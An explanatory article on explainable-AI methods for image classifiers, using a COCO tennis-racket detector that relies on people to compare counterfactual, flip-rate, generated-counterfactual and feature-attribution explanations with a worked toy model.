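# Five kinds of explanation for what an image classifier relies on: counterfactual, feature attribution, concept-based, example-based and performance-based

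## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a person?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "tennis racket". Nearly all of today's image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants are set by training on pictures that people have labelled by hand. Training pushes the network's answers towards the right labels but doesn't dictate which parts of the picture those answers depend on, so a network can become very good at detecting tennis rackets partly by using something else in the photograph. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of research that builds tools for finding out what such a program uses. Five kinds of explanation address that question: counterfactual, feature attribution, concept-based, example-based and performance-based. One well-measured case, a racket detector whose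 answers depend on whether a person is in view, is enough to show how they differ.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the products, usually replaces negative sums with zero, and passes on the results. These intermediate results are the network's internal activations. ResNet18, the network in the racket case, has eighteen layers and around eleven million weights. Its second-to-last layer turns the whole photograph *x* into a list of 512 activations, *h*(*x*), called the photograph's representation.

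The final layer turns that list into a score for each label. For "tennis racket" the arithmetic is

score(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*)

where *w* is a list of 512 weights belonging to that label, *b* is one further constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each label has its own *w* and *b*, so one photograph can score high for "tennis racket", "person" and "car" all at once. A score of 0.9 looks like a probability of 90%, though nothing guarantees that nine in ten such photographs contain a racket. To get from a score to a yes or no, the user sets a decision threshold, most often 0.5, and the program predicts "racket" whenever the score reaches it.

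During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. For a photograph with score *s*, the usual penalty is −log *s* if it shows a racket and −log(1 − *s*) if it doesn't, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Many different settings of the weights give a low penalty on the same photographs. Bell and Wang (2024) state in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

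### Rackets and people in COCO

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a large public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) took a ResNet18 pretrained on other images and trained it further on COCO to detect tennis rackets, among many other things. They found that rackets appear in 3% of the images and people in 54%, and that 99% of the images with a racket also contain a person.

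Whether a racket is present and whether a person is present sort the photographs into four groups. In every 10,000 photographs, those rounded percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| **Racket** | Both: 300 | Just Racket: 3 |
| **No racket** | Just Person: 5,100 | Neither: 4,600 |

Groups of this sort are standard. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, defines one group for each pairing of a label with an attribute that might mislead the model.

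The table shows why people are useful for detecting rackets. Only about one in eighteen photographs with people contains a racket, so a person is weak evidence for one. But the absence of people is very strong evidence against a racket, because fewer than one in a thousand photographs without people contain one. A network that lowers its racket score whenever nobody is in view will lose almost nothing on COCO, and it may gain on photographs where somebody is holding a blurred racket.

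### Occurring together, relying, and relying spuriously

That people and rackets occur together is a claim about photographs. Counting settles it, and nobody needs to run the classifier at all.

The model relies on people if its prediction depends on whether a person is present, so that removing the person without altering the racket can change the prediction. Testing this requires altering pictures and running the model again. Plumb and colleagues covered the people in Both images with grey boxes, and the racket prediction changed 63% of the time.

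Whether this reliance is spurious depends on what the word "racket" means and where people will use the model. Probing the network cannot establish that it is spurious, because what counts as a racket does not depend on the network.

Plumb and colleagues found that counting how often two objects appear together in training images does not reliably show whether a model relies on one to detect the other, and that the inference fails in both directions. For each of 13 pairs of objects, they built training sets of 2,000 images in which they controlled how often a target object appeared with its companion. The share of images with the companion that also contained the target ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%. They then measured accuracy on a balanced set, where the companion carries no information about the target and a model that depended on it would do worse. For 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy dropped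 little or not at all even as the correlation in training became nearly perfect, so those models relied on the companion little or not at all.

A classifier can also rely on a person when people are not correlated with the object it is looking for. People appear in 54% of COCO's toothbrush photographs, the same share as in the whole collection, so a person's presence doesn't indicate whether there is a toothbrush. Yet toothbrush and person are among 29 pairs for which removing the companion object changed the model's prediction at least 40% of the time. A plausible reason is that the count ignores how people appear, and a face close to the lens is a different cue from a pedestrian in the distance. Reliance can also be negative. Cats are rarer in photographs with ties than in COCO generally, and the trained model treats a cat as evidence that there is no tie.

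The statistical meaning of "spurious" is not enough to explain what is wrong with the racket detector. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. The correlation between people and rackets is spurious in this sense, because a game of tennis puts both in the frame, but so are many useful correlations. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the nights vary together because both depend on the moon, and a model could predict one from the other fairly well.

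A review of the machine-learning literature on spurious correlations, which started with 65 papers, found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations on four practical grounds: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the correlation fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it causes harm. The first two objections apply to the racket detector, because a person is not part of a racket and rackets in a shop window have no players holding them. The third is weaker, because people also take a blurred shape in a tennis player's hand for a racket. Whether the fourth applies depends entirely on what the detector is for.

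For the racket case, the relevant sense of "spurious" combines relevance with generalization. A pattern is spurious if the model relies on something that isn't part of the label's meaning and may not accompany the labeled object elsewhere. Ye and colleagues' formal definition requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Since a person clearly helps to predict a racket in COCO, this requirement must refer to the label's meaning or to photographs from other places. Plumb and colleagues use nearly the combined test, but leave the verdict to a user, who can mark each pattern their method finds as spurious or valid. They add that repairing a spurious pattern may not be worthwhile when one is certain that the mix of photographs won't change. For example, relying on a person would do little harm to a racket detector that runs only on footage of tennis matches.

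### An invented racket detector

A real network has far too many weights for anyone to check an explanation against them by hand, so the worked examples use an invented, untrained detector that fits in one line. It takes two facts about a photograph instead of pixels. Its score is the clarity of the racket (0.6 for a clear racket, 0.3 for a faint one, 0 for none) plus 0.4 if a person is present. It predicts "racket" when the score is 0.5 or more.

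| Racket | Score with a person | Prediction | Score without a person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | racket | 0.6 | racket |
| Faint | 0.7 | racket | 0.3 | no racket |
| Absent | 0.4 | no racket | 0 | no racket |

Suppose also that among 100 Both images, 63 show a faint racket and 37 a clear one. The illustrative model then reproduces the measured 63%. It is still simpler than the real model in other ways. For instance, it never detects a racket that isn't there, whereas real detectors do.

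This model relies on people by construction, since its formula adds 0.4 to the score of every photograph that contains a person. Removing the person from a photograph with a faint racket lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3, which changes the label. With a clear racket, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the label stays the same. The person in the second photograph affected only the score, so an answer to whether the model relied on her has to specify whether it is about the score or the label.

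Whether removing the person changes the label also depends on the threshold, even though the formula for the score stays the same. With a threshold of 0.65, removing the person would change the label in all 100 Both images. With a threshold of 0.25, it would change the label in none of them, but the model would also label every photograph of a person as containing a racket.

### Five kinds of explanation

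A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the picture that changes the prediction, such as removing the person. Feature attribution gives each pixel or region a number for how much it matters to one prediction, and usually displays these numbers as a coloured picture called an attribution map. A concept-based explanation measures how strongly the score responds to a human idea such as "person", which it represents as a direction in the model's internal activations, called a concept vector. An example-based explanation presents other pictures, usually from the training set, such as those most similar to the picture in question or those that most influenced the model. A performance-based explanation reports how often the model is right on a describable part of the data, called a slice, such as the photographs of rackets without people.

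Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as "the label of this photograph would change without the person". A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as "the label would change in 63 of 100 such photographs". Attribution maps are local because each describes a single picture, and performance figures are global because a success rate is calculated over many cases. Counterfactual, concept-based and example-based explanations can be either.

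Going from local explanations to a global one is laborious for images. Someone has to look at one picture after another, infer what each explanation means, and then judge whether the explanations show a consistent pattern. Plumb and colleagues describe this as a main drawback of the usual way of looking for spurious patterns, and it is why they summarize each pattern as a single percentage.

### How other authors divide the field

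There is no standard list of explanation types, and published lists only partly match these five. The closest for images is in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, which sorts methods by what they return: saliency maps (another name for attribution maps), concept attribution, prototypes (examples that typify a class) and counterfactuals. Its list for data in tables omits concept attribution and adds if-then rules. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also has five types, but the fifth is rules rather than performance-based explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) has three: attributions, examples, and "function-based" explanations, meaning models or structures simple enough to follow directly.

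*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses a racket detector as its running example, sorts methods into eight groups, each tied to a technical objective. The eight groups are local and global versions of four ideas: attribution, counterfactuals, approximation, which imitates the model with a simpler one, and sample importance, which looks for the training images that mattered most. There is no separate group for concept-based methods or for measurements of performance.

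Nearly all such lists leave out performance. The other kinds of explanation account for the model's output, but checking whether that output is correct also requires knowing the right answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) has one taxonomy for model output and another for model quality. But if a racket detector's accuracy drops when people are missing, that is also evidence of what it relies on, so it makes sense to count performance as a kind of explanation.

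Other disagreements concern where a method goes. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, class counterfactuals as examples. Their reason lies in one way of finding them: search the training set for the picture nearest to *x* that gets a different prediction,

CF(*x*) = the training image *x*′ that minimizes dist(*x*, *x*′), subject to prediction(*x*′) ≠ prediction(*x*).

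The retrieved image is an ordinary photograph from the collection, so it is an example. A copy of *x* with the person painted out is also a counterfactual, but it does not come from a collection. Poché and colleagues include concepts among example-based explanations for a similar reason, since the easiest way to convey a concept that has no name is to show patches of images that share it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead links concepts to attribution. In that framework, an attribution method can score concepts just as it scores features of the data, and concept-based explanations are distinguished by their vocabulary.

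*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and traces much of the confusion to the different ways they sort methods. Some sort by how a method extracts its information, some by the result it delivers, and some by independent dimensions, such as whether an explanation is local or global. Others mix all of these. One taxonomy calls counterfactuals a "local explanation" and another calls them an "example-based explanation". Both can be right, because the first label describes scope and the second describes the form of the result. LIME, a popular method that varies an input and fits a simple model to the responses, is variously classified as a surrogate model, a simplification and a measure of feature importance.

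Some discrepancies are more serious. Two of the taxonomies distinguish attribution methods that perturb the input from methods that use the network's gradients or structure, but one places DeepLIFT and integrated gradients the opposite way round from the other.

In Speith's terms, the five kinds of explanation differ mostly by result: an altered picture, a map, a number for a concept, a set of other pictures, or a success rate. Such categories overlap, and Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that a hybrid method can have several valid labels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a method that combines concept-based explanation with feature attribution. It finds the regions of a picture most strongly associated with a concept such as "grassland", finds the regions that contributed most to the label "cow", and measures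 how much the two sets of regions overlap.

The racket example in Chen and colleagues contains a less obvious overlap, between counterfactual explanation and feature attribution. Their imagined team computes a counterfactual, the image regions that must change to turn "tennis racket" into "no tennis racket", and displays those regions as if they were a saliency map. Anyone who reads the display as feature attribution assumes that the regions that had to change are also the most important. That assumption can be wrong in the illustrative model. In a photograph with a faint racket and a person, erasing either one changes the label. A method that makes the smaller edit would erase the racket and highlight only that, although the racket contributed 0.3 to the score and the person 0.4.

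## What does a counterfactual explanation show?

The photograph with a faint racket and a person has two correct counterfactual explanations, one without the racket and one without the person. Which one the user gets depends on the procedure. One procedure searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction and shows the picture before and after. The user then has to work out what changed and guess whether the same change would matter in other pictures. The other procedure applies a chosen change, such as removing the person, to many photographs and reports the percentage of predictions that flip. That percentage needs little interpretation, but someone has to think of the change beforehand.

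### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search a general form. Their concern was people affected by automated decisions, who may want to know what would have led to another outcome. For an input *x*, the method looks for an altered input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

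Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered input, *y*′ is the target score the user wants, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original. The squared term is a prediction loss, which shrinks as the score approaches the target, and λ sets its weight relative to the distance. In practice, the program solves for *x*′ with a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

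For data in tables, Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance between the feature's values and their own median). A change in a feature that varies widely therefore costs less. Adding absolute differences also favours solutions that alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which are easier to communicate.

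The illustrative model shows how the two terms trade off against each other. Suppose the racket covers 2% of the faint-racket photograph and the person covers 20%, the distance is the share of the picture altered, and the target score is 0.3.

| Edit | New score | Prediction loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Erase the racket | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Remove the person | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

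Changing nothing minimizes the objective when λ is below about 0.13, erasing the racket does so between 0.13 and 18, and removing the person does so above 18. Removing the person involves ten times the distance of erasing the racket, but it brings the score exactly to the target. A search that stops as soon as the label changes will stop before it removes the person, so her absence from the explanation doesn't show that the model's score is independent of her.

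Wachter and colleagues make the same point about a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which shows that the prediction depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, but that isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which one can get by starting the search from different random points.

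The search has a worse problem with photographs, because they contain a great many adjustable numbers, and changing lots of them imperceptibly is often enough to change the classifier's label. Computer scientists call the result an adversarial example. DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". Such an explanation is correct but useless, because the viewer sees two tennis photographs that look identical but have different labels.

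One way out is to allow only changes that people can see. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, cut the image *I* into segments and look for a set of segments *E* that satisfies

*C*(*I* \ *E*) ≠ *c*, and *C*(*I* \ *E*′) = *c* for every smaller set *E*′ inside *E*

where *C* is the classifier and *c* the original class. Removing all of *E* changes the class, in other words, and removing only part of it does not. Their algorithm, SEDC, first tries each segment alone. If none suffices, it takes the most promising candidate, the one whose removal lowers the score most, and tries adding each of the other segments to it. With neural networks the result can include a superfluous segment, so a final pass may have to check the subsets.

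For the faint-racket photograph, both {racket} and {person} meet the definition. When sets are the same size, SEDC chooses the one that produces the larger drop in the score, so it would show the person, whereas the search by area showed the racket. The results differ for the same model and photograph because the two methods define "smallest" differently.

### Removing the person and counting the flips

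SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), the method of Plumb and colleagues, avoids that choice by fixing the edit in advance. For a target object and a companion object, its identification step estimates

flip rate = P( prediction(*x* without companion) ≠ prediction(*x*) | *x* ∈ Both )

This is the probability that removing the companion changes the predicted label of a random photograph that contains both objects. For rackets and people, it is the 63% measured with grey boxes. The illustrative model gives the same figure, because removing the person changes the label of all 63 photographs with faint rackets and none of the 37 with clear rackets.

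The method compares each photograph with an edited copy because ordinary photographs with and without people differ in other ways. A racket without a player is more likely to be lying on a bench or hanging in a shop, and a model might miss it because of the setting.

COCO's outlines let a program repeat the measurement for many pairs of objects. Plumb and colleagues did so for all pairs with at least 25 training images in Both, about 2,700 pairs, and sorted them by flip rate. The rate was 40% or more in 29 pairs. Individual rates can be imprecise. For a pair with only 25 images, 40% means ten flips, and the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 59%. But chance alone is unlikely to have produced the list, because a pair with a true rate of 10% would have ten or more flips in 25 images less than once in 10,000 tries.

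These five pairs are among the 29:

| Target | Companion | Photographs with the companion, in all of COCO | Photographs with the companion, among those with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Dog | Sheep | 1% | 3% |
| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

Tie and cat form a negative pattern, in which removing the cat can make the model detect the tie. The flip rate counts label changes in both directions, so a negative pattern and a positive one can have the same percentage, and only the direction of the changes distinguishes them. Plumb and colleagues report that earlier methods had found only positive patterns. Their own method may still miss many negative ones, because it needs enough photographs that contain both objects, and objects in a negative pattern seldom appear together.

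Sheep are no more common in photographs with birds than in the rest of COCO, yet removing them often changed the prediction for "bird". Like toothbrush and person, this pair shows that a classifier can rely on an object that isn't correlated with its target. The controlled training sets had already shown that a classifier doesn't always rely on a correlated object. On those sets, the flip rate broadly agreed with the accuracy test, because it generally changed more with the correlation in the eight pairs whose accuracy had clearly dropped.

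The search over pairs covers only objects that somebody has outlined. COCO's object labels don't include tennis courts, so the search can't show whether the detector also relies on the court.

### When removing the person changes nothing

A low flip rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose that every racket is clear and that the illustrative model now gives a score of 0.6 to any image that contains a racket, a person or both, and 0 to any other image. Removing the person from a Both image leaves the racket, so the score stays at 0.6 and the label never changes. But adding a person to an empty scene raises the score from 0 to 0.6 and produces the label "racket" every time.

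| Edit | Flips in the original model | Flips in the either-suffices model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person from Both | 63% | 0% |
| Remove the racket from Both | 100% | 0% |
| Remove both from Both | 100% | 100% |
| Add a person to Neither | 0% | 100% |

If we only remove one object at a time, the either-suffices model appears to rely on neither people nor rackets, although it uses nothing else, because the remaining object is enough to keep the prediction. SEDC would handle this case better, because when removing single segments didn't change the prediction, it would try pairs and return {racket, person}. Plumb and colleagues propose a similar extension to their identification step, using other starting groups and edits that remove two objects at once.

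Removing the target object can lead to a different mistake, which is to conclude that the background is irrelevant. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers replaced seals with plausible ice in 44 images, and the detector no longer found anything in 36 of them (82%). They concluded that it relied on the seals' shape rather than on the background. The experiment shows that the background alone was rarely enough for a detection, but the detector may still have used the background together with the seals. In the original illustrative model, removing the racket flips the prediction on all 100 Both images, even though that model also relies on people.

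### Flips that come from the edit

A flip is evidence about the person only if the person's absence caused it. But a grey box also hides whatever else was inside the rectangle, perhaps the ball or part of the net, and adds a large flat shape of a kind that photographs rarely contain. Plumb and colleagues took care not to cover the racket, so a racket can end up against plain grey with no hand or court around it.

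Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much such patches by themselves distort a classifier's predictions. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of photographs and recorded the labels from a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. The labels soon changed, even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. Many of the new labels were "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", so the network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's predictions had little connection to what was still visible.

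A vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches, allows cleaner removal because the program can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that such a network's predictions then held up even with large parts of the picture missing. ResNet18 needs a complete grid of pixels. Training it further on partly blacked-out pictures would reduce the problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports success with a lighter remedy, which recalibrates the outputs of an existing classifier. But both remedies alter the model, and a flip rate measured on the altered model may not hold for the original.

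Plumb and colleagues checked whether grey boxes could account for their results by measuring how often covering an object changed a prediction in general. The mean was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, so the box alone is a poor explanation for 63%. However, these figures include boxes of every size, and those over tennis players may be larger than most. Covering an equally large piece of background in the same photographs would be a stricter control. In unedited photographs, where there are no boxes, the detector also misses far more rackets when nobody is in view.

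Inpainting fills the hole with background from a generative model instead of grey. The result looks more like a photograph, but its content now depends on the generator. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often add unwanted random objects, and prompts such as "empty" or "background" tend not to prevent this. If a bench appears where the player stood, the bench may have changed the label. An edit can also remove too little. If the player's shadow remains on the court, it might keep the racket score up and hide a real dependence on people. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), a study of driving systems, researchers reviewed the edits and discarded those with such traces, for example the red glare of a taillight after the car had been removed.

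Repeating the experiment with a different image editor is a useful check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and AI models describe scenes, used two inpainting models built on different principles, and its main finding held with both. Plumb and colleagues tried grey boxes, inpainting and pasted-in objects in their controlled experiments, and all three indicated that the models relied on the companion.

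If different fills give the same result, that rules out a quirk of one colour or one generator, but not an effect common to all of them. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of image search, may contain an example. The researchers kept an object and blanked out everything around it. When searches failed, it was because the network treated the blank area as content and matched the object to pictures of plain backgrounds. Yet the measured dependence on context was stable across different fills.

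### Generated counterfactuals

Many recent methods combine the search with a generative model, so that the program chooses the change but can only make realistic ones. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the task as

minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0 and *x*′ ∈ *M*

where a negative score means that the label has flipped and *M* is the set of realistic images. Nobody can write *M* down. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, stands in for it, because what comes out of such a network tends to resemble the photographs it learned from.

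Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that realism alone doesn't get rid of adversarial examples. A classifier's score has small irregular dips even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will find them. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), works as follows:

1. It trains a copy of the classifier whose score varies more smoothly, so that the search follows broad trends instead of local dips.
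2. It adds noise to the photograph, cleans it with the diffusion model, and calculates which adjustment would lower the copy's score. Running this calculation back through the cleaning steps suppresses adjustments that would look unnatural.
3. It resets parts of the picture to their original pixels, so that the change stays confined to a few places, and repeats until the real classifier changes its answer.
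4. It starts again with the changes it has already used locked, which forces the next counterfactual to be different.

For the racket detector, locking means that if the first attempt on the faint-racket photograph erased the racket, the second would have to leave the racket unchanged and could remove the person instead.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses pretrained image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 for the same purpose and handles faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present a faster method, DiDAE, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. It converts the photograph into the internal representation of a large pretrained network, moves that representation a single step along one direction, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. On face photographs, DiDAE makes about 14 counterfactuals a second,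 while SCE takes 50 seconds to make one. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, report the change in words instead of a picture.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call a counterfactual true if it changed the feature that defines the class, and false if it flipped the prediction without doing so. If the class is defined by a racket, a picture with the racket removed would be a true counterfactual. If the player were removed instead and the model answered "no racket" although the racket was still there, the counterfactual would be false. False counterfactuals are the ones that expose the spurious pattern. In the paper's procedure, counterfactual knowledge distillation, a "teacher" sorts the pictures, and the procedure adds the false counterfactuals to the training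 data with their original labels. The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation.

Published success rates for these methods should be read with care, because "flip rate" has a different meaning there. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), for example, uses the term for the share of images for which the method produced a picture that changes the prediction. That measures how well the search works. A search could erase every racket and score 100% on a detector that ignores people completely.

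A stricter version counts a flip only if a smoothed copy of the classifier also changes its prediction, which excludes many adversarial examples. Bender, Kunz and colleagues applied it to a synthetic task called Square, where the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness almost always matches the square's in the training images. The flip rate was between 1% and 8% for three earlier methods (ACE, FastDiME and DiME), 82% for DiDAE and 92% for SCE.

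Counterfactuals can pass even this test for the wrong reason. With a classifier for blond hair, SCE passed it on 96.5% of the face photographs and DiDAE on 58.9%. But many of SCE's edits changed the label by adding masks and odd textures to the faces, which can also change the smoothed copy's label. The researchers therefore give most weight to whether counterfactuals help repair the classifier, since edits that merely fool it do not. They measure the share of the remaining error that retraining removes, using real photographs in which the misleading cue is no longer informative. DiDAE did better on the faces (35.5% against 23.4%) and SCE on Square (90.6% against 77.0%).

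The choice of method can determine whether a counterfactual reveals a spurious pattern. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues tried to repair a classifier on Square, its accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of label and background, started at 51.1%. It stayed there with counterfactuals from ACE or DiME, but rose to 88.1% with FastDiME and 94.5% with SCE. One reason they give is that the weaker methods tend to make changes that affect few pixels. The misleading background in Square is large and the relevant square is small, just as a player usually takes up far more of a photograph than a racket, so methods that make small edits tend to miss this sort of pattern.

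In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared counterfactual knowledge distillation with four other repair methods on small, heavily skewed datasets and found it the most consistently effective. Both also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

DiDAE can also search for patterns without being told what to look for, by trying thousands of directions and ranking them by how often they flip the classifier's answer. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, after arranging its training data so that it would rely on jets of water. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips predicted by a simplified linear copy of the classifier. The real classifier changed its answer on 109 of the generated pictures, and a further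 check confirmed that the intended feature had changed in 92 of those. The direction with the second-most predicted flips had 309, but only 4 were confirmed after the same tests.

In a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars, trained on ordinary data, the same procedure found a shortcut that the researchers had not seen reported before. An automatic tool had named the direction "tracks", but the before-and-after pictures showed that it represented a view along a railway line receding into the distance. Many of the edits changed the whole scene, often leaving no railway car in it. The model still classified these scenes as "freight car", so something in them was enough to produce that label, but the before-and-after pictures differ in too many ways for a viewer to tell which difference was responsible.

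## What does feature attribution show?

Feature attribution leaves the photograph unchanged. It gives each part a number for its importance to one score, and a coloured map shows these numbers. Nearly every method defines "importance" differently. Many methods also compare the photograph with a baseline, which is a stand-in for an empty photograph, so someone still has to choose what to put in the player's place.

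### Four ways to make a map

The simplest map uses the gradient. For each number *x*ᵢ in the photograph,

importance of *x*ᵢ = ∂score(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient for a pixel's colour value is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed very slightly. To calculate it, a program runs the photograph through the network and works backwards from the racket score, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. It combines the gradients for each pixel's three colour values into one number and draws the result. A gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only tiny changes. For example, the either-suffices detector gives 0.6 to any photograph with a racket, a person or both. When both are present, no small change affects the score, so the gradient is zero everywhere, a problem called saturation.

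Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following a path from a baseline image *x̄*, often a black one, to the photograph, and averaging the gradients along the way:

importance of *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂score(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The first factor makes the attribution zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a player's black shirt therefore gets no importance, however much the network depends on it.

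Grad-CAM works near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. For a photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layers of ResNet18 produce a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 activations in each. The representation *h*(*x*) is the average over the 49 cells. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score, before σ, with respect to every activation in the grid, and averages these gradients over the cells to get one weight *a*ₖ for each of the 512 kinds of activation. Then

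importance of cell *c* = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*c*))

where *A*ₖ(*c*) is the *k*-th activation in that cell. The program stretches the grid over the photograph and colours it. In ResNet18 each *a*ₖ is simply the final-layer weight *w*ₖ divided by 49, so a cell's importance is the amount it adds to *w* · *h*(*x*), or zero if it subtracts something. The implicit baseline is a cell whose activations are all zero. Because the formula discards negative amounts, a map for "tie" could not show that a cat counted against the tie. The cells are also less local than they look. Each one's activations depend on much more of the photograph than the patch beneath it, so a bright cell over the racket may owe some of its brightness to the player.

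LIME treats the network as a black box. It cuts the photograph into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A segment's coefficient in that formula is its importance. The baseline is whatever covers the hidden segments, often plain grey. The network may respond to these patches themselves, which is also a problem when grey boxes are used to measure flip rates.

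Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the payoff is the score and the players are the *p* features of the photograph, such as its segments. Feature *j* receives

φⱼ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* \ {*j*} of [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] · ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) )

where *N* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present and the baseline replaces the others. In words: start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in every possible order, and average how much the score rises when *j* arrives. With 49 regions there are about 563 trillion sets to evaluate, so programs such as SHAP, the best-known implementation, estimate the values from a sample.

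| Method | A part is important if | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a tiny change in it would change the score a lot | none |
| Grad-CAM | its late-layer activations add a lot to the score | activations of zero |
| LIME | showing it raises the score, across many partly hidden copies | the fill |
| Shapley value | adding it raises the score, averaged over all orders | an image, or a collection of images |

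### Shapley values in the racket detector

The illustrative model is small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. For the photograph with a person and a faint racket, the baseline is an empty image, which scores 0. Adding the racket first raises the score to 0.3, and then adding the person raises it to 0.7. Adding the person first raises the score to 0.4, and then adding the racket raises it to 0.7. In both orders the person adds 0.4 and the racket adds 0.3, so these are their Shapley values. With a clear racket, the person's value is still 0.4 and the racket's is 0.6.

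| Both images | Racket | Person | Ranked first | Label after removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 with a faint racket | 0.3 | 0.4 | person | no racket |
| 37 with a clear racket | 0.6 | 0.4 | racket | racket |

The person receives an attribution of 0.4 in all 100 maps, but removing her changes the label in only some of the photographs. Nobody can tell which ones from the maps alone, because the maps don't contain the decision threshold.

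Seeing only one of these maps could mislead a reader. A clear racket is enough for a detection by itself, but its map still gives the person two fifths of the score, which might suggest that the decision depends on her. The same map ranks the racket first, which might suggest that the detector works as intended, although it needs a person in most other images. A map of a faint racket ranks the person first, but she wouldn't trigger a detection by herself, because 0.4 is below the threshold. Averaging the 100 maps doesn't help much. The mean is 0.41 for the racket and 0.40 for the person, so the racket ranks slightly higher even though the model loses 63% of its detections without people.

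A program can explain the label instead of the score, by counting "racket" as 1 and "no racket" as 0. In a photograph with a faint racket, neither the racket nor the person is enough by itself to produce the label "racket", so each gets 0.5. With a clear racket, the racket gets 1 and the person gets 0. These values agree with the flips. But gradient methods can't explain the label, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attribution maps usually explain the score.

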